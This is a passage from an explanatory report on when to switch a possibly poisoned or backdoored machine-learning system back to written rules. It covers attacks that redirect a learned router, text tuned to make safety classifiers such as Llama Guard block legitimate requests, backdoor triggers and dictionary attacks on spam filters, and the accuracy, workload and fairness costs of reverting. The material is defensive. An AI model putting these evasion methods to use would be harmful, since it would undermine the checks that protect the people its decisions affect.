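which is about 28 percent after ten weeks. This also changes how strong the evidence of poisoning has to be. In the earlier example, the owner should revert if the probability was above 15 percent, based on a loss of 0.04 per decision under the rules. If that loss rises to 0.07, the threshold becomes 30 percent. A bank that was right to revert in the first week might be wrong to continue in the tenth, even if it has learned nothing new about the model.

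### Protecting the switch and the rules

One tested defence is to train the switch to resist manipulation. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) studied a learned router that sends each case either to a model or to one of several experts. An attacker could make small changes to the input that send cases to the wrong place, overload an expert, or direct paid work to an accomplice. On a set of photographs with simulated experts, such changes reduced accuracy from 72.8 to 17.2 percent. With a router trained to resist them, accuracy was 49.8 percent under attack, but without an attack it was 67 percent, lower than with the ordinary router. When the attacker tried to send everything to a weak expert, accuracy fell to 13.4 percent with the ordinary router and to 64.8 percent with the hardened one.

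Owners can also limit how many cases the switch may send to the fallback automatically. The app store could allow 500 human reviews a day, but it would still have to approve, reject or delay the other submissions. Zhou and colleagues found the same problem when they limited the length of a check. A limit on reverting the whole service is easier to justify, because a person can look at the evidence before the rules take over. But a real attack continues while that person decides.

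Requiring two independent alarms makes it harder for an attacker to force a reversion. Zhang and colleagues did not test such a combination, but they tested whether text written to trip one safeguard would also trip another. Text tuned on Llama Guard 3 made the related Llama Guard 2 block 66 percent of legitimate requests, but made GPT-4o block only 0.7 percent. A second detector similar to the first would therefore add little protection. The result for GPT-4o partly reflects its general resistance to the attack, and an attacker who knew about both alarms could tune the text on both. Requiring two alarms also means missing more real attacks. If each alarm independently catches 90 percent of attacks, both will go off for only 81 percent.

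Reverting only the affected inputs keeps the model working for everyone else, but it does not prevent the attack by Lorenz and colleagues, whose system already switched one input at a time. This approach works best when the owner can also limit how often each source can cause a fallback. If the app store allowed each developer 20 human reviews a day, an attacker would need 400 accounts to cause 8,000 reviews a day. A trigger in a shared library would get around this limit, since the submissions would come from honest developers. The store would have to find the library and deal with it separately.

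Lorenz and colleagues conclude that a fallback must be able to handle the full load, not just occasional difficult cases. Written rules are better suited to this than people, because a computer can usually apply them to every case at little cost. An attacker who triggers the fallback then causes less accurate decisions instead of a backlog. If people review the cases, the owner needs either a large reserve of staff or a reliable limit on how many cases an attacker can send to them. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) works towards such a limit in theory by trying to bound how often a classifier abstains on an attacker's inputs without letting it make any mistakes.

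Keeping the rules secret slows down an attacker, but test payments can still reveal a fixed limit. The bank could choose its limit at random between €300 and €700. A payment of €500 would then fail about half the time, and criminals who wanted to be sure of success would have to stay at or below €300, which is 40 percent less per payment. The bank should not choose a new limit for every attempt, because a criminal who tried the same €500 payment three times would have about an 88 percent chance of getting it through. Keeping each card's limit the same for a day would prevent this.

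## What reverting costs

Switching from a learned model to written rules usually reduces accuracy immediately. Researchers have measured the loss for email filters and hospital warning scores, with very different results.

### Accuracy in email

Cormack and Lynam, in *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation*, ran several versions of SpamAssassin on all 49,086 messages that one person received between August 2003 and March 2004. Spam made up 82 percent of this mail. Each version started with an empty memory and received the messages in their original order. Cormack and Lynam gave some versions the right label after every message to imitate a careful user.

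| Version of SpamAssassin | Legitimate mail lost | Spam missed |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and learned half, careful user | 0.07% | 1.51% |
| Learned half alone, careful user | 0.17% | 2.10% |
| Rules and learned half, default automatic training | 0.07% | 7.49% |
| Rules and learned half, trained on its own verdicts | 0.11% | 8.11% |
| Rules alone | 0.19% | 9.49% |

The rules alone let about 3,800 spam messages into the inbox and lost 17 legitimate ones. The full filter with a careful user let in 605, or 13 fewer a day, and lost 6. Because most of this person's mail was spam, missing 9.5 percent of the spam would have left an inbox that was about 30 percent spam, up from 6 percent. He had started using a filter in 2002, when spam passed 20 percent of his mail and he overlooked two important messages.

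If half of all mail is spam and every mistake does equal harm, the rules add a loss of about 0.04 per message. The earlier dictionary attack example assumed 0.03, so the higher figure would raise the threshold for reverting in that example from about 17 percent to between 22 and 23 percent.

The loss is much smaller on average with the default automatic training, which missed only two percentage points less spam than the rules did. But that version improved over time. In the researchers' fitted curves, its miss rate fell from 16 percent at the start to 2.7 percent at the end, when the rules were missing 11.4 percent. An owner therefore loses more by turning off a filter that has been learning for months than by turning off a new one.

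These percentages describe one person's mail more than 20 years ago, and both spam and filters have changed since.

### Accuracy on hospital wards

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores used to warn hospital staff when a patient is getting worse. Three are commercial AI products. The other three add up points for abnormal measurements, like the paper chart in the earlier hospital example. The study applied all six to 362,926 hospital stays in the Yale New Haven Health System between 2019 and 2023, and tested how well each predicted death on the ward or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours.

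The table gives each score's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated above one who did not. Guessing would give 0.5. The researchers also set a moderate and a high alarm level for each score, matching them as closely as possible to the standard levels of NEWS, the National Early Warning Score.

| Score | Type | AUROC | Patients flagged, moderate level | Deteriorations caught, moderate level | Deteriorations caught, high level | Median warning, high level |
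|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | AI | 0.895 | 20.3% | 83.8% | 76.1% | 11 hours |
| NEWS2 | Points | 0.831 | 29.5% | 82.2% | 65.4% | 6 hours |
| NEWS | Points | 0.829 | 31.8% | 84.2% | 67.3% | 8 hours |
| Rothman Index | AI | 0.828 | 21.0% | 70.7% | 47.5% | 0 hours |
| Epic Deterioration Index | AI | 0.808 | 33.5% | 82.0% | 53.7% | 1 hour |
| MEWS | Points | 0.757 | 36.3% | 82.6% | 64.9% | 5 hours |

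A hospital would lose accuracy by reverting from eCART to NEWS but gain accuracy by reverting from the Epic index to NEWS. At the moderate level, NEWS caught 370 more deteriorations than the Epic index while flagging 6,170 fewer patients, so a hospital using the Epic index would have a good reason to switch even without an attack. Hundreds of hospitals use the Epic index, according to *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*.

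The comparison has some weaknesses. Four of its authors also helped develop eCART, according to the author list of *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025), and Edelson is also affiliated with AgileMD, the company that obtained US regulatory clearance for eCART. These conflicts make eCART's lead less certain, but they give the researchers no obvious reason to favour NEWS over the Epic index. The researchers calculated eCART and the point scores afterwards from patients' records, whereas staff could see the Epic and Rothman scores at the time and may have prevented some of the deteriorations those scores predicted. In two earlier studies at other hospitals, the Epic index appeared to do better than NEWS.

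### Why the loss differs between tasks

Edelson and colleagues say eCART probably leads because its type of model handles combinations of measurements and missing values well, and because it uses dozens of additional inputs, especially trends. A patient with a long-standing abnormal heart rhythm may score points on a chart every day, while a model that uses trends can take into account that nothing has changed. An owner could get part of this advantage by adding inputs to the rules. Two of eCART's most heavily weighted inputs are the highest breathing rate and the lowest systolic blood pressure of the past 24 hours, which a nurse could read from the patient's record.

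The point scores probably do well because a few measurements provide most of the warning, and clinicians already know which ones. The evidence in email is spread over thousands of words. The words that help identify spam differ between recipients, and spammers change their wording to get past filters. For the pedestrian detector that Delseny and colleagues describe, nobody can name a few measurements that would identify a pedestrian, so there may be no set of rules that performs nearly as well as the model.

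Card fraud is probably more like spam, because fraudsters adapt as spammers do. The 58 percent gap between Trustly's main model and its last layer is only a rough guide to how much performance is lost by reverting to rules, since that layer may not consist of written rules.

### Workload and delay

The drop in AUROC from 0.895 to 0.829 means many more false alarms. At the moderate level, NEWS caught 66 more deteriorations than eCART but flagged 41,540 more patients. Over the four years and eight months of the study, that is about 24 more patients a day, or three to four on each of the seven campuses. If a nurse needs 15 minutes to check each extra patient, the added work is a little under an hour a day per campus.

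This count includes each patient only once, however many alarms they set off, so the real workload would be higher. NEWS was at or above its moderate alarm level in 6.0 percent of readings, compared with 3.3 percent for eCART. Only 9.5 percent of those NEWS readings came in the 24 hours before a patient deteriorated, compared with 17.3 percent for eCART. Edelson and colleagues warn that staff are likely to ignore a score that is often wrong.

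At the high level, the two scores raise similar numbers of alarms, but reverting from eCART to NEWS shortens the median warning from 11 hours to 8 and misses 1,473 more deteriorations. Earlier research suggests that patients may do better if they reach intensive care within four to six hours of meeting the criteria for deterioration. Eight hours is enough for that in a typical case, so the missed deteriorations are probably the more serious loss. It is unclear how many patients either loss would harm, because few rigorous studies have tested whether warning scores improve patients' outcomes.

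### Keeping the rules ready

Rules become less accurate if nobody edits them. In the SpamAssassin test, the share of spam that the unchanged rules missed rose from 7.7 to 11.4 percent in eight months, while the learning filters showed no such decline. The test may have favoured the rules, because Cormack and Lynam chose the version that was current in February 2004, and SpamAssassin's developers could have seen spam from most of the test period before they released it. If the odds of missing a spam message kept rising at the same rate, another two years without edits would bring the miss rate to about 31 percent, although spam may not keep changing at that speed.

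An owner can pay someone to keep the rules up to date, but that means maintaining two systems and normally relying on one. Practising with the rules also causes mistakes. In the earlier example, a bank let its rules decide 200 of its 200,000 daily payments. If the rules get 4 percent wrong and a clean model gets 1 percent wrong, the bank makes six more mistakes a day. Running the rules in the background without acting on them avoids those mistakes, but the staff who would have to deal with blocked payments get no practice.

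### Lost human skill

Staff who rely on a model every day may become worse at working without it, which matters if the fallback sends difficult cases to people. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect in doctors who use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The system was on for some days and off for others.

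The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after. The drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. In Fortune (2025), Romańczyk called the result a surprise and suggested that overreliance on AI partly caused it.

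The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with or without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Even with AI switched on, doctors in the second period found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, a lower rate than before they had the system. If AI helps doctors find adenomas, as many randomised trials have found, the lower rate may mean that the patients or working conditions had changed, though it could also be chance. The average number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy stayed almost the same.

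A later trial found no lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
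|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

In the Norwegian trial, neither the inexperienced nor the experienced doctors changed significantly between the first and last phases. In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31 percent after adjustment. The Norwegian confidence intervals allow for a fall of at most 21 percent among the inexperienced doctors and 24 percent among the experienced ones, so a lasting loss as large as the Polish one seems unlikely. But the trial did not count smaller polyps, and the inexperienced doctors kept learning over its roughly two years, which could have hidden a loss of skill. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* finds similar reassurance in a study by Okumura and colleagues. Pedersen and colleagues caution that because that study lasted three years, it is hard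 to separate the effect of AI from ordinary learning.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may fade once the AI is gone, because the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. If so, an owner who reverts should expect the worst performance at first and plan extra checks for that period. Occasional practice without AI would also not be enough, since the Polish doctors worked without it in almost half their colonoscopies during the second period. The evidence is still thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

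### Who bears the mistakes

A rule can apply the same condition to everybody and still affect some people much more than others. Suppose 5 percent of a bank's customers recently moved to a new city, and each of them makes ten large payments a month to unfamiliar shops, while every other customer makes one. If the bank blocks all such payments, the recent movers make about 34 percent of the blocked payments.

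Hospitals face a similar problem with fixed thresholds. *Comparison of early warning scores for predicting clinical deterioration and infection* tested general scores such as NEWS alongside three designed for pregnant women and new mothers, whom the usual limits may not fit. The loss from reverting can also vary between hospitals, so an owner who measures only the average would miss the differences. In the comparison by Edelson and colleagues, switching from eCART to NEWS lowered the AUROC by 0.054 on one campus and 0.085 on another.

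Robodebt, an Australian government scheme for recovering welfare payments, shows how much harm a simple written formula can do. The government averaged people's income over a longer period and used the average to decide whether they had been overpaid benefits. The scheme didn't replace a learned model, so it was not a reversion.

Averaging gives the right answer only for people whose income is steady. In a hypothetical example, a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly claims benefits for the other half. Her average over the year is $1,000 a fortnight, so the formula counts $1,000 of income in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100, the formula produces a false debt of $5,850. Someone who earned $1,000 every fortnight would get no false debt.

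The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to ifa's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme ‘cruel and crude’*. The government settled a class action in 2020 and reduced all debts based on averaging to zero, according to an overview from APRA (2024), Australia's financial regulator. A royal commission later found that the scheme had produced inaccurate results and broken the legal rules for calculating income. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted its verdict that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

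The formula was short enough to check by hand, yet the scheme lasted more than four years. An organisation that writes emergency rules after an attack should therefore test them on the groups for which they are most likely to give wrong results, and let people challenge a decision before it costs them money.

### Skewed data for the next model

Some of the cost appears only when the owner retrains the model. A bank that blocks a payment usually can't observe whether it would have turned out to be fraudulent, so the data it collects while using the rules covers mainly the payments the rules allowed. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, call this the selective labels problem, in which past decisions hide the true outcome of some cases. In lending, nobody can observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid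 the loan (*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, 2023). *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other examples in medical testing, hiring, policing and content moderation.

Suppose the bank handles 100,000 payments during a reversion, and its rules block the 5,000 that are large and go to unfamiliar shops.

| Payments | Number | Actually fraudulent | What the bank observes |
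|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | 95,000 | 95 (0.1%) | 95 frauds |
| Blocked | 5,000 | 250 (5%) | Nothing |
| All | 100,000 | 345 (0.345%) | 95 frauds |

If the bank retrains only on the allowed payments, the training data will contain no large payments to unfamiliar shops. The model might assign these payments the same fraud risk as the others and predict 5 frauds in 5,000 instead of 250. When the bank switches from the rules back to the model, most of those frauds could get through.

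In symbols, the bank wants to choose parameters θ that minimise the expected loss over all payments, but training on the allowed ones minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(X,Y,\theta) \mid O=1\right]$$

where X is the payment, Y is whether it is fraudulent, ℓ is the loss, and O is 1 if the rules allowed it. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that training on such a subset can aim at the wrong target. The bank would do no better by labelling every blocked payment as fraud. It would then put 4,750 false labels into its own training data and teach the new model to copy the rules.

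When a bank blocks a payment, it usually doesn't learn whether the payment was fraudulent. This problem, known as selective labels, arises with both learned models and fixed rules, but it can be harder to correct with rules because they block every payment of a certain kind. The usual statistical correction gives more weight to the few similar payments that got through, and a fixed rule lets none through. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that standard corrections often fail for selective labels. The bank's older records may include such payments, but the attacker could have poisoned those records.

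Lenders sometimes use reject inference, in which a model estimates the missing outcomes. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes one version that extends a model of the cases with known outcomes to the rest. This can work if both groups follow the same pattern, but the bank in this example can't check whether they do. In simulations of child welfare decisions, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) found that selective labels lowered the accuracy of every method tested except one that predicted the human decisions, which are always on record.

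Different analysts can supply some of the missing outcomes, because one may approve a case that another would refuse. The bank could also let through a random tenth of the payments that its rules would block. Among those 500 payments it should see about 25 frauds, enough to estimate the fraud rate at between roughly 3 and 7 percent. At €800 per fraud, this would cost about €20,000. The bank has to start collecting this data during the reversion, because it can't recover the missing outcomes afterwards.

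### What the owner gets in return

Decisions based on readable rules are easier to challenge and correct, because an analyst can find the condition that blocked a legitimate payment and edit it. Staff can also check a NEWS score against a public table, whereas Epic has not published a peer-reviewed study of how it developed its index. But as Robodebt shows, someone with authority still has to act on the problems people find in the rules.

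The rules' mistakes are also easier to predict. Before switching, the bank can apply its rules to an earlier month's payments, count how many they would block, and arrange enough staff to answer the calls. It can't plan for a backdoor in the same way, because the attacker decides when to use the trigger.

The most valuable benefit of reverting may be time to investigate. Suppose the person in the SpamAssassin test turned off the learned half of his filter for two weeks after a dictionary attack. At the average rates in that test, he would get about 180 more spam messages in his inbox and probably lose no more than one additional legitimate message. If he instead kept using a poisoned filter that misclassified 36 percent of legitimate mail, as SpamBayes did, it would misclassify about 190 legitimate messages in the same two weeks. If the investigation took a year, the rules would have time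 to become outdated, and the filter would make more errors than the two-week rates imply.
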